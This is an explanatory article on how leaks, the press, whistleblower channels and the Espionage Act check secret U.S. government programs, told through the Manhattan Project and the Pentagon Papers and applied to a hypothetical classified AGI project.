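# Leaks, the Press and the Espionage Act as Checks on Secret Government Programs, from the Manhattan Project to a Classified AGI Project

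## Secrecy, leaks and the Espionage Act: how the law works

A small number of people outside a secret U.S. government program normally oversee it. Intelligence agencies have inspectors general, internal watchdogs with the power to investigate. A committee in each chamber of Congress oversees the agencies and their budgets, and a court must approve some kinds of surveillance. All of these overseers depend on the executive branch to tell them which programs exist. If they aren't told about a program, or if they know about it and choose not to act, only the people inside the program are left to object.

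Sometimes one of those people talks to a reporter. A leak is a disclosure of secret information to someone not authorized to receive it, usually a reporter, and the insider who makes it is the reporter's source. Many leaks are crimes, but Americans learned through leaks about the secret history of the Vietnam War and about wiretapping without warrants. Leaking is in that sense a de facto check, because it restrains the government in practice though no law gives it that role. The American cases begin in the 1940s with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The same questions now arise about a classified project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. As far as outsiders know, no such project exists. Nobody has written a special law for leaks from one, and the statutes that would apply are mostly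 old, with the main one dating from 1917.

### Who may know a secret

Officials classify information by the damage they expect from its release. "Confidential" means damage to national security, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. The governing executive order requires the official who applies the label to be able to identify or describe the harm, according to *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, Congressional Research Service, 2023). In practice, officials classify far more than that test would suggest. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls the habit "rampant" and blames administrations of both parties.

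A clearance is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with material up to a given level. To see a particular document, the holder also needs a reason connected with the job. The most sensitive programs are divided into compartments, which restrict access to named people, even among those with a high clearance. For leaks, the compartment matters more than the clearance level because it determines how many people know the secret and could disclose it.

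Everyone with access to classified information signs nondisclosure agreements. A new employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, signs three: one for classified information in general, one for compartmented information, and the agency's own. The NSA defines the duty as lifelong. Signers must submit their writings for review before publication and report other people's unauthorized disclosures, and they may not confirm or deny even what newspapers have already printed.

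Congress forbids agencies to spend money enforcing a nondisclosure agreement unless it contains a set paragraph preserving the signer's right to go to Congress or an inspector general. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found the paragraph missing from the template for electronic access to compartments. Individual offices write their own briefing sheets from that template, and clicking to acknowledge one counts as signing. Two NSA officials opened their own sheets during interviews and found that they lacked the paragraph. The agency had no list of the agreements it had written, so the inspectors could not check them all. NSA employees do take yearly training on whistleblowing, and management agreed to fix the forms. But the paragraph was missing where the fewest people know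 the secret and a reminder would matter most.

Agreements of this kind may soon reach well beyond classified work. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) proposed a standard form for new and existing federal employees that covers "non-public" information generally. The draft expressly keeps the right to make disclosures authorized by law. Government Executive (2026) reported that by August members of both parties had criticized the draft for its likely chilling effect.

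### The authorized channels

An authorized channel is a lawful way for a cleared employee to make a complaint. Intelligence employees need their own channels because the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers other federal workers, excludes them. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) traces how Congress and the White House gradually filled this gap.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a procedure for employees and contractors to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. They go first to the agency's inspector general. The term covers serious abuses and violations of law in an intelligence activity, lies to Congress or the willful withholding of important facts from it, and reprisals against people who report such things. It excludes differences of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether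 the complaint is credible and, if so, send it to the agency head, who has seven more days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's directions for protecting the secrets in it. No court may review the agency's actions at any stage.

The 1998 act did not protect employees from punishment. President Obama added that protection in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids agencies to demote or dismiss employees, or revoke their clearances, for reporting wrongdoing to a superior or an inspector general. The directive also widened what employees may report beyond illegality to include gross waste, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It may therefore protect an employee who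 reports a program as lawful but dangerous, but not one who merely thinks it unwise. Congress wrote these protections into statute in 2014 and added members of the intelligence committees to the people an employee may tell. In 2018 it extended specific protection to contractors.

Enforcement of whistleblower protections is weak. An employee who alleges a reprisal can ask the agency's inspector general to investigate, then request review by a three-member panel chaired by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all 18 intelligence agencies. Even if the panel agrees with the employee, the agency head only has to consider its recommendation. The statute gives no right to sue over a revoked clearance. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls protections without an independent enforcer "toothless" in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community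 Whistleblowers*. Inspectors general are also easy to remove. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that President Trump had fired nearly 20 of them across the government by June 2026.

Two complaints show where the channel can be blocked. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, held it back after receiving advice from two sources. The White House Counsel's Office told him that executive privilege covered much of the complaint, and Justice Department lawyers advised him that the call was not an "intelligence activity". Congress learned of the complaint because another provision required the inspector general to report an unresolved dispute with the director.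 The complaint led to Trump's impeachment, and in 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent. In ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), the director's office accused the 2019 inspector general of relying on "politicized actors" and second-hand evidence.

The later complaint, filed in May 2025, accused Gabbard herself of withholding access to classified information for political reasons, among other things, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The acting inspector general judged that allegation not credible. She reached no finding on a further accusation against an unnamed federal agency, the Freedom of the Press Foundation notes in *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers*. Under the statute the employee could still go to Congress once the director had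 given directions. The complaint reached eight senior members of Congress on February 2, 2026, heavily redacted. Three weeks later the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees wrote, in a letter from Senator Warner's office (2026), that the employee still had no directions and that the administration had cited executive privilege to withhold the underlying intelligence report. Gabbard's press secretary denied any delay and said the classified details had made the review much harder, as Klepper (2026) reported in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*. The complaint may well have been as weak as the acting inspector general thought, but the employee could not take it to Congress without directions from the official it accused.

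### What the Espionage Act forbids

No single American statute makes it a crime to disclose classified information as such. Prosecutors rely mainly on the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917 after the United States entered the First World War. The provisions that matter for leaks are in sections 793 (*Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*) and 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 794 covers spying and is included here for comparison.

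| Provision | Who can commit it | What it protects | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 793(d) | Someone with lawful possession or access | National defense documents, objects and information | Willful; for information, also reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| 793(e) | Someone with unauthorized possession or access | The same | The same | 10 years |
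| 793(g) | People who conspire to break section 793, once one of them acts on the plan | The same | As for the planned offense | As for the planned offense |
| 798 | Anyone | Classified information about codes and communications intelligence | Knowing and willful | 10 years |
| 794(a) | Anyone who passes material to a foreign government or its agents | National defense documents, objects and information | Intent, or reason to believe, that it is to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life; death in some cases |

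Under 793(d) the government has to prove that the defendant lawfully held or had access to the material, that the material related to the national defense, and that the defendant willfully passed it to a "person not entitled to receive it". It is also an offense to keep the material after an official entitled to it has demanded it back. Subsection (e) applies to people who were never authorized to have the material, and they commit an offense by failing to hand it over even if no one has demanded it. The wording of (e) is not limited to government employees and covers a reporter who has a leaked document, though the government has never prosecuted a traditional news organization for receiving and publishing a leak.

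The Act's category of "national defense information" is older than the modern classification system and not identical to it. In 1941 the Supreme Court called national defense a "generic concept of broad connotations". Lower courts have since narrowed it a little by requiring that the government held the information closely and that its release be at least potentially damaging. A classification stamp is strong evidence on both points but not conclusive. In the 1988 appeal of Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who gave satellite photographs to a magazine, one judge wrote that treating the stamp as conclusive would turn the Act into the "simple Government Secrets Act which Congress has refused to enact".

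"Willfully" in the Espionage Act usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. In cases involving information rather than documents, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. An employee who describes a memo aloud is therefore harder to convict than one who hands over a photocopy. At least one judge has narrowed this difference by holding that a cleared employee's reason to believe can largely be inferred from the fact that the information was classified.

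Section 798 covers only classified information about codes, ciphers and communications intelligence, including what the government learns from that intelligence. This is most of what the NSA does. The section explicitly prohibits publishing such information. Mulligan and Elsea read it as requiring that the disclosure harm the United States or help a foreign government at its expense, though the punctuation would also allow that requirement to apply only to the "use" of secrets. The section does not prohibit giving information to a committee of Congress that lawfully demands it, but this exception does not cover an employee who volunteers the same information. A separate statute protects "restricted data" about nuclear weapons.

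### Why motive is no defense

Leakers often say they acted for the public good, but that motive isn't relevant to any element of the provisions in the table. "Willfully" concerns whether the defendant knew the act was forbidden, and "reason to believe" concerns what the material could do, so a person can meet both requirements while hoping to stop a crime. The phrase "or to the advantage of any foreign nation" broadens the test further because it doesn't require harm to the United States.

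In a 2006 case against two lobbyists, one federal judge did read more into the statute. He held that for information, as opposed to documents, the government must prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. Later judges declined to follow him, and an appeals court cast doubt on his reading. A public-interest defense, which would let defendants argue at trial that the disclosure did more good than harm, would need an act of Congress or a new constitutional ruling. Courts have not so far found one in the First Amendment. They say that the potential damage must be more than speculative, but they mostly accept the government's word that it is. Mulligan and Elsea found that, as of 2023, no one had ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure. *Weaponizing the Espionage Act*, published by Just Security,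 makes the same point about the text and adds that the restraint of presidents and prosecutors has done more than the statute's wording to keep it from being used against journalists.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 also keeps the argument from reaching the jury. Congress passed it to deal with "graymail", a defendant's threat to reveal secrets in open court unless the government drops the case. Before trial, the defendant must give notice of any classified information the defense expects to disclose. The judge then decides, in a hearing that can be closed, which items are relevant and admissible. The government may offer to replace those items with an unclassified summary, or with a written admission of the facts they would prove, as long as the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to make a defense. If the judge finds the substitute inadequate and the Attorney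 General still objects to disclosure, the judge will ordinarily dismiss the charge or impose a lesser sanction on the prosecution.

At the hearing, the judge is likely to rule that a leaker's evidence of what the program did, or of the reforms that followed its exposure, is irrelevant. But a prosecutor who wants to convict someone for exposing a deeply compartmented program may have to disclose more of it to the court than its managers would like, and the government sometimes chooses not to pursue the case.

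### Leaks, plants, complaints and spying

American law does not define a leak. Mulligan and Elsea quote a working definition from the legal scholar David Pozen, in which a government insider gives confidential information to a member of the media, outside any formal process and expecting anonymity. In a plant, an official with authority over the secret deliberately gives it to a reporter, or has a subordinate do it, perhaps to defend a policy or to test public reaction. A plant is not a crime, because someone entitled to release the information approved its release. Both can appear in print as "officials said", so a reader may not be able to tell them apart. Much of what appears in the press falls between the two, where a superior hinted at approval or knowingly let the disclosure happen.

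A whistleblower complaint is lawful because it goes only to people entitled to receive it, but for the same reason it may never become public. At the other extreme, spying for a foreign state falls under section 794, which depends on who receives the information. It allows far harsher punishment than section 793, up to death where the material concerns nuclear weapons, war plans or communications intelligence. Publication can inform a foreign government as thoroughly as a spy would, but prosecutors have treated leaking and spying as different crimes, charging leakers under section 793.

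### One employee, three listeners

Suppose an NSA analyst cleared for a compartmented program finds that it records Americans' phone calls without the warrants the law requires. She has a classified memo that proves it.

If she takes the memo to the inspector general, she commits no crime and makes a protected disclosure. Deadlines of 14 days and then seven follow, so the intelligence committees should hear of it within about three weeks. If her superiors then remove her from the program, she can file a reprisal complaint, but she will lose if the agency shows that it would more likely than not have removed her without the disclosure. The Director of National Intelligence can also forbid the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to investigate, on grounds of vital national security interests, but must explain this to the committees within seven days.

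Suppose she goes instead to a member of Congress she trusts. Members do not go through the clearance process; they see secrets because of their office and, in practice, their committee. If this member sits on an intelligence committee, the 2014 statute protects her from reprisal. The Just Security article *SSCI Could Shake Up the Intelligence Community's Whistleblowing System* argues that the rules conflict even then, because the 1998 procedure would have her go through the inspector general first. If the member sits on, say, the agriculture committee, the 2014 statute does not protect her. Whether she has also committed a crime depends on whether an elected legislator is a "person not entitled to receive" the memo, a phrase the Espionage Act does not define. She could cite an old statute that guarantees federal employees the right to give information to members of Congress. The government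 would answer that the President controls access to secrets, a power presidents have long claimed against Congress too, and a careful lawyer would advise her not to test the question.

Giving the memo to a reporter leaves much less room for argument. She held it lawfully and willfully passed it to someone not entitled to receive it, so 793(d) fits. Because the memo describes communications intelligence, 798 fits as well, and each offense carries up to ten years. If she and the reporter planned the handover together, the wording of 793(g) could cover them both. No whistleblower law protects her, and the program's illegality helps her little. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, but on a charge under 793 the jury would consider whether the memo was closely held and potentially damaging, and a memo about an unlawful interception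 program can easily be both.

### The four steps of a working leak

A leak can restrain a secret program only if someone who knows about the program discloses it, someone publishes the disclosure, and an institution responds.

Secret programs are compartmented so that a technician with a badge may see one component of a system for years without learning what the system is for. As a result, only a small fraction of the people on the payroll may understand enough to object. Whether those few tell anyone depends on what they expect to happen to them. The Espionage Act discourages leaks, while distrust of the authorized channels can encourage them. DeVine observes that employees who trust the official channels are more likely to use them, and that those who don't may keep quiet or go outside. Each reprisal or stalled complaint may therefore push some people toward the press and frighten others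 into silence.

Before they publish, editors have to believe the source, understand the material and decide that printing it is worth the risk. They have sometimes held a story for months at the government's request. It is very hard for the government to obtain a prior restraint, a court order forbidding publication in advance. Whether it can punish publication afterwards remains an open legal question. Once the story is out, someone with power has to act on it. Congress can hold hearings or cut off funding, a court can take up a lawsuit it would earlier have dismissed for lack of proof, and an agency can close a program it no longer wants to defend. The agency can also continue the program openly and concentrate on finding the source.

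## The Manhattan Project: a large secret and its 1,500 leaks

The Manhattan Project, which the U.S. Army ran from 1942, built the atomic bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most Americans first heard of it when President Truman announced the first bombing. But Army security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, and Soviet spies learned of the project before the FBI did, according to Smithsonian Magazine. People still cite the project as proof that a government can keep an enormous secret, but that is only partly right.

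Employment peaked at 125,310, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was high, so the total was much larger. Wellerstein, a historian, estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of what the country spent on the war. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, construction crews turned over at an average of 20 percent a month, so thousands of people who had worked at the site soon left it.

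### What the workers knew

Most people who worked on the project had little to tell, because the Army divided the work into compartments. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, officials broke up the plant blueprints so that no one person saw much of the overall design. They told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and they had plant managers spread orders for raw materials over several firms to disguise what the materials were for. Workers at one of the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, got a plausible but false account of what they were producing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and applied it to members of Congress as well as machinists.

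The scientists disliked compartmentalization. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the project by eighteen months. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, after a month. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on an exception for his senior staff. They wore white badges, generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, and could attend his regular talks on the project's progress, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

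The Army also watched what people said and wrote. Censors at Los Alamos inspected every letter going in or out and questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles he mailed to his wife. Every worker on the project signed a pledge of silence. Undercover agents investigating suspected spies posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers, and others served as bodyguards to the leading scientists.

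### Mostly loose talk

The count of leaks comes from the Army's internal history of the project. The Department of Energy released the history's security volume in 2014. According to the Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from September 1943, investigators looked into more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information and took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage.

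Most of the 1,500 cases seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons that contrasted the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. A project employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand, a warning not to do it again and a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply.

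These were leaks only in a loose sense. The figure counts the cases that security officers opened, including remarks that never reached a reporter or a spy, and leaves out whatever the officers missed. That is about three cases per thousand workers, but a rate of careless talk is poor evidence of how often insiders will deliberately take secrets to the press. Few of the workers had a reason to want the project exposed. According to FAS, the internal history credited the project's security mainly to patriotism, loyalty to the men at the front and the belief that publicity would help the enemy.

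### What reached print

Censorship of the American press during the war was voluntary. The Office of Censorship circulated lists of subjects for editors to avoid, and it could rebuke a newspaper but not fine one. Groves and the head of Army intelligence at first resisted adding atomic energy to its lists, fearing this might do more harm than good. They gave in when an assistant director of the office, a former newspaper editor, insisted there was no other way to keep the story out of the papers.

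On June 28, 1943, the office asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or a list of materials that included uranium. The confidential note went to 2,000 daily newspapers and 11,000 weeklies, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction (2017). The government had in effect told every newsroom which subject mattered, and it relied on all of them not to report it. It let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news, because total silence about the Army's land seizures would have attracted more attention. The officer in charge at Hanford promised local editors the story when it broke, and he later said he had kept that promise on the day Hiroshima was bombed.

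The system failed several times. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and wire services picked up the story. Around the same time, several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system about secret work near Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

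*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) is about an article that the *Cleveland Press* published on March 13, 1944. The columnist John Raper had come across Los Alamos on vacation in New Mexico. Under the headline "Forbidden City", he named the laboratory and Oppenheimer, gave the site's rough location and size, and repeated local gossip about huge explosions, chemical weapons and a beam that stopped engines. Censors prevented *Time* from following up. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

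Security officers concluded that Raper had no inside source and had put his story together from Santa Fe gossip and an entry in *Who's Who*. Any German agent who read the paper could have done the same, and Wellerstein thinks luck helped a good deal in keeping the secret. The History News Network reports that he has also called the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon "something of an 'open secret'" in Washington. The information was available, but editors who might have put it together for the public had agreed not to.

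### Seven members of Congress

Until 1944 the project used money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. Project leaders then estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, which was too much to hide without help from members of Congress. President Roosevelt had Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues brief three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June. The seven promised to get the money approved without discussion of its purpose.

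The appropriation appeared in the military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the sum at $800 million. Edmondson went through the record of the floor debates and found nobody who questioned the item. She also retells a story from Sam Rayburn, then Speaker of the House. Rayburn saw one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter, guessed from the congressman's face what he had given away, and took the reporter aside. "If you're a good American," he told him, "you're not going to write about this." The reporter never did. The story rests on Rayburn's own later account, but it's the closest thing in the project's history to a modern leak, because someone who knew the secret told a journalist.

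Two legislators outside the group pressed for answers. Harry Truman, then a senator who led a committee on waste in war spending, dropped his inquiry when Stimson asked him to. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, accepted a refusal in 1943 but threatened in February 1945 to object to the project's funds. In May he and four colleagues spent two days touring Oak Ridge under Groves's guidance and went home satisfied. Members of Congress first saw the plants less than three months before the bomb was used, after the project had spent nearly all its money.

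### What Stalin knew

Soviet intelligence began receiving reports on atomic bomb work in the fall of 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb*. A Soviet physicist also noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. Stalin learned of the project three years before Truman did, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. When Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little interest, and Truman boasted in a note on the back of a photograph that Stalin had not understood.

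The Soviets got their best reports from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who arrived with the British team, had begun spying in Britain. He was a senior scientist in the division that worked out the theory of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, approached the Soviets in late 1944 and gave them an update on the same weapon. Gibson's *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (2025) names two more spies there, the Army machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer, whose role did not become public until 2019. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets would have built a bomb without espionage, but that espionage let them build it much faster and more cheaply.

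The Army thought it had stopped the spying. It had identified suspects at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, which dismissed them. The internal history concluded that quick action had kept any "substantial amount" of information from getting out. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes this conclusion from a page declassified that year.

Publication could have done harm even though Stalin knew about the project. The wartime enemies were Germany and Japan, and U.S. officials found no evidence during the war that either had spied on the project. A front-page story in 1943 would have reached Berlin when the project's leaders feared that Germany might be ahead. It would also have spread the secret far beyond the few Soviet officials who saw the spies' reports.

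The espionage of Fuchs and Hall weakens a common argument for secrecy, that rivals don't know what the public doesn't know. Pledges, press codes and appeals from a Speaker worked on most voters, editors and legislators, who were willing to follow rules, but not on Fuchs and Hall. Compartments did more to hinder spies, but they were weakest among the senior scientists at Los Alamos, where Fuchs worked. An official deciding in 1945 whether to tell Congress more could not have cited this espionage as a reason to do so, because he believed the Soviets had learned little.

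The case also does not show that half a million people could keep such a secret in peacetime. The country was at war and united, thousands of editors had agreed to cooperate, and the few legislators who knew about the project approved of it. People in Congress told Edmondson that nothing similar could happen now, because a member would quickly tell the press. She was less sure, because senior members of the national security committees tend to keep things to themselves.

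### Objections that stayed inside

By 1943 the fear of a German bomb was easing, and some scientists began to worry about what would follow the war (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb program. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues and published them only in 1985.

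The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the work by then, and its scientists had time for second thoughts (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). On June 11, 1945, a committee there completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. Its seven signers included Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A committee advising him had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, and on June 16 its scientific panel said it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

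Szilard then wrote a petition to the president arguing that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified at least until the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. About 70 scientists in Chicago signed it, and it went through Army channels while Truman was at Potsdam. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. After Japan stopped fighting, the Manhattan District, the Army office in charge of the project, wrote to Szilard that the limits on releasing information still applied.

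None of the dissenters went to the press. In 1971, while newspapers were printing the secret history of the Vietnam War, Rabinowitch wrote to the *New York Times* that he had spent sleepless nights before Hiroshima wondering whether to tell the public what the government was planning. He now thought he would have been right to tell them.

June 1945 was probably the best moment for a leak. Germany had surrendered, and no public body had debated how to use the bomb. But officials' objections to a demonstration would also have applied to a leak. If warned, Japan might try to intercept the bomber or move American prisoners to the target, and the bomb might fail to go off. An editor would also have had to break the press code while Americans were still dying in a war that most of the country wanted over quickly. The scientists' warning might have started a debate, or the censors might have stopped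 the story as they had stopped *Time*.

### The model for an AI project

Officials now invoke the Manhattan Project when they talk about AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Officials use the comparison mostly to call for money and urgency.

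Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She finds the comparison useful where it highlights the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch alone or a chief executive who decides to release a model. But a launch can kill millions within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with such threats, and a race would reduce that time.

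The analogy is also a weak guide to secrecy. The Manhattan Project too grew out of public science, since physicists had published openly on fission until 1940. But unlike the atomic bomb in 1942, advanced AI is already on sale to the public. The Army hid the purpose of Oak Ridge from most of the people who worked there. A classified AGI project could hide its existence, methods and progress, but it could not keep reporters or rivals from knowing what kind of technology it was trying to build.

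## The Pentagon Papers, 1971–1973

None of the scientists who objected to dropping the atomic bomb took their objections to a newspaper. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had helped plan the Vietnam War and then turned against it, gave reporters most of a secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam. The government tried to stop newspapers from publishing it and lost in the Supreme Court. It also put Ellsberg on trial, but the judge dismissed the case before a verdict because of government misconduct.

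### A history hidden from the president

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered the study in 1967, when he had come to believe that the United States should withdraw its troops and negotiate. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion*, 36 people worked on it for more than a year. They produced 47 volumes, with about 3,000 pages of analysis and 4,000 pages of documents.

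The Defense Department made only 15 copies and stamped every page "Top Secret–Sensitive". No law or regulation recognized the word "Sensitive", which officials often put on material that might embarrass them. Sims (1993), in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers*, reports that Morton Halperin, who supervised the project, later said the real purpose of the classification was to keep President Johnson from learning of the study and canceling it. Sims adds that no part of the study was in a compartment, which made it less tightly held than the most sensitive programs.

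The first newspaper articles covered 1964 and 1965. They reported that the United States had secretly raided North Vietnam for months before August 1964, when Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution authorizing a wider war. The raids were secret from American voters but not from North Vietnam, where they took place. Officials had drafted the resolution before the reported attacks on American ships that supposedly prompted it. By September 1964 the administration had concluded that it would have to bomb the North, while Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of restraint. In April 1965 he decided to use ground troops on the offensive and hid the change from the public. Kobrick (2019), in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, notes that the newspapers found the same habit of misleading the public in every administration since Truman's.

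### From Congress to the newspapers

Ellsberg had written much of the study's section on President Kennedy's policy. In 1969 he read the whole study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, and began copying it with help from a colleague, Anthony Russo. He urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read it. He also gave excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, including Senator George McGovern, but none would make the study public. In November 1969 Senator J. William Fulbright of the Foreign Relations Committee had asked the Pentagon to declassify the study, but it was still Top Secret 19 months later.

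In March 1971 Ellsberg gave his copies to Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times*, which spent about three months on them and published its first article on June 13. Nixon had never heard of the study, and at first he thought mainly about how its criticism of his Democratic predecessors might help him. Sims writes that Kissinger told him he would look like a "weakling" if he did nothing. The Justice Department then asked a federal court for a prior restraint, and on June 15, after three articles, a judge ordered the *Times* to stop.

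Ellsberg, by then in hiding, arranged for other papers to get copies. The *Washington Post* began its own series on June 18. When the courts stopped the *Post* too, more papers took up the story, including the *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times*.

Ellsberg did not give the newspapers the four volumes on secret efforts to negotiate an end to the war, because he feared that publishing them would damage the talks or give Nixon an excuse to break them off.

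### What the Supreme Court decided

The federal government had never asked a court to stop a newspaper from publishing information the paper already had. Judge Murray Gurfein in New York, who was hearing his first case, stopped the *Times* for a few days to take evidence. After a day of testimony, some of it in closed session, he refused a longer injunction because officials had not convinced him that printing "these historical documents" would seriously breach national security. Judge Gerhard Gesell in Washington reached the same conclusion about the *Post*. The appeals courts disagreed on whether the government should get another chance to prove its case. The Supreme Court took both cases, heard argument on June 26 and ruled four days later.

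The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) to let the newspapers publish. Its unsigned opinion, only three paragraphs long, says that the government carries "a heavy burden of showing justification" for a prior restraint and had not met it, but doesn't say what would have been enough. Each justice also wrote a separate opinion.

Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment forbade any order blocking publication. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Thurgood Marshall relied on the separation of powers. He thought courts should not block this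 kind of publication when Congress had refused, in 1917 and again in 1957, to pass laws that would have covered it.

Lawyers usually treat Stewart's wording as the test. Sims points out that if the government had met it, Stewart and White would probably have joined the three dissenters to uphold an injunction.

The three dissenters objected first to how quickly the cases had been decided. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that no judge in either case knew all the facts, and that the *Times* had kept the documents for months and then demanded an answer within days. John Harlan, writing for all three, would have let judges ask only whether the subject fell within the president's power over foreign relations and whether the Secretary of State or Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable harm. A president with a cooperative Secretary could pass that test for almost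 any secret military program.

### Why the newspapers could still have faced charges

The government had asked for an injunction, so the Court did not have to decide whether the newspapers had committed a crime. White discussed the question anyway. He thought a prior restraint needs an unusually strong justification that a criminal conviction does not, so the government's failure to get an injunction was little evidence that a prosecution would fail. Congress had chosen to protect defense secrets through the deterrent effect of criminal penalties. He read section 793(e) of the Espionage Act as covering a newspaper that kept the documents, even if it never printed them. Stewart joined this opinion, and Burger said he agreed with much of it.

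Douglas disagreed. He noted that three of the eight sections in the Act's chapter mention publishing but section 793 does not, so Congress apparently had not meant it to cover the press. Gurfein had made a similar argument. Marshall thought this reading plausible but not the only one possible. A federal grand jury investigated possible crimes in the release and publication of the study, as Justice White recorded in a related 1972 opinion, but prosecutors never charged the newspapers.

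Under the ruling, therefore, a court cannot forbid a publisher to print a secret it already has unless the government shows that grave harm is close to certain. The ruling does not protect the source or give reporters a right to obtain secrets. It also leaves Congress some room to allow such orders by statute, because White and Marshall both stressed that no statute authorized the injunction. In 1979 a judge relied on a statute about nuclear secrets to bar a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

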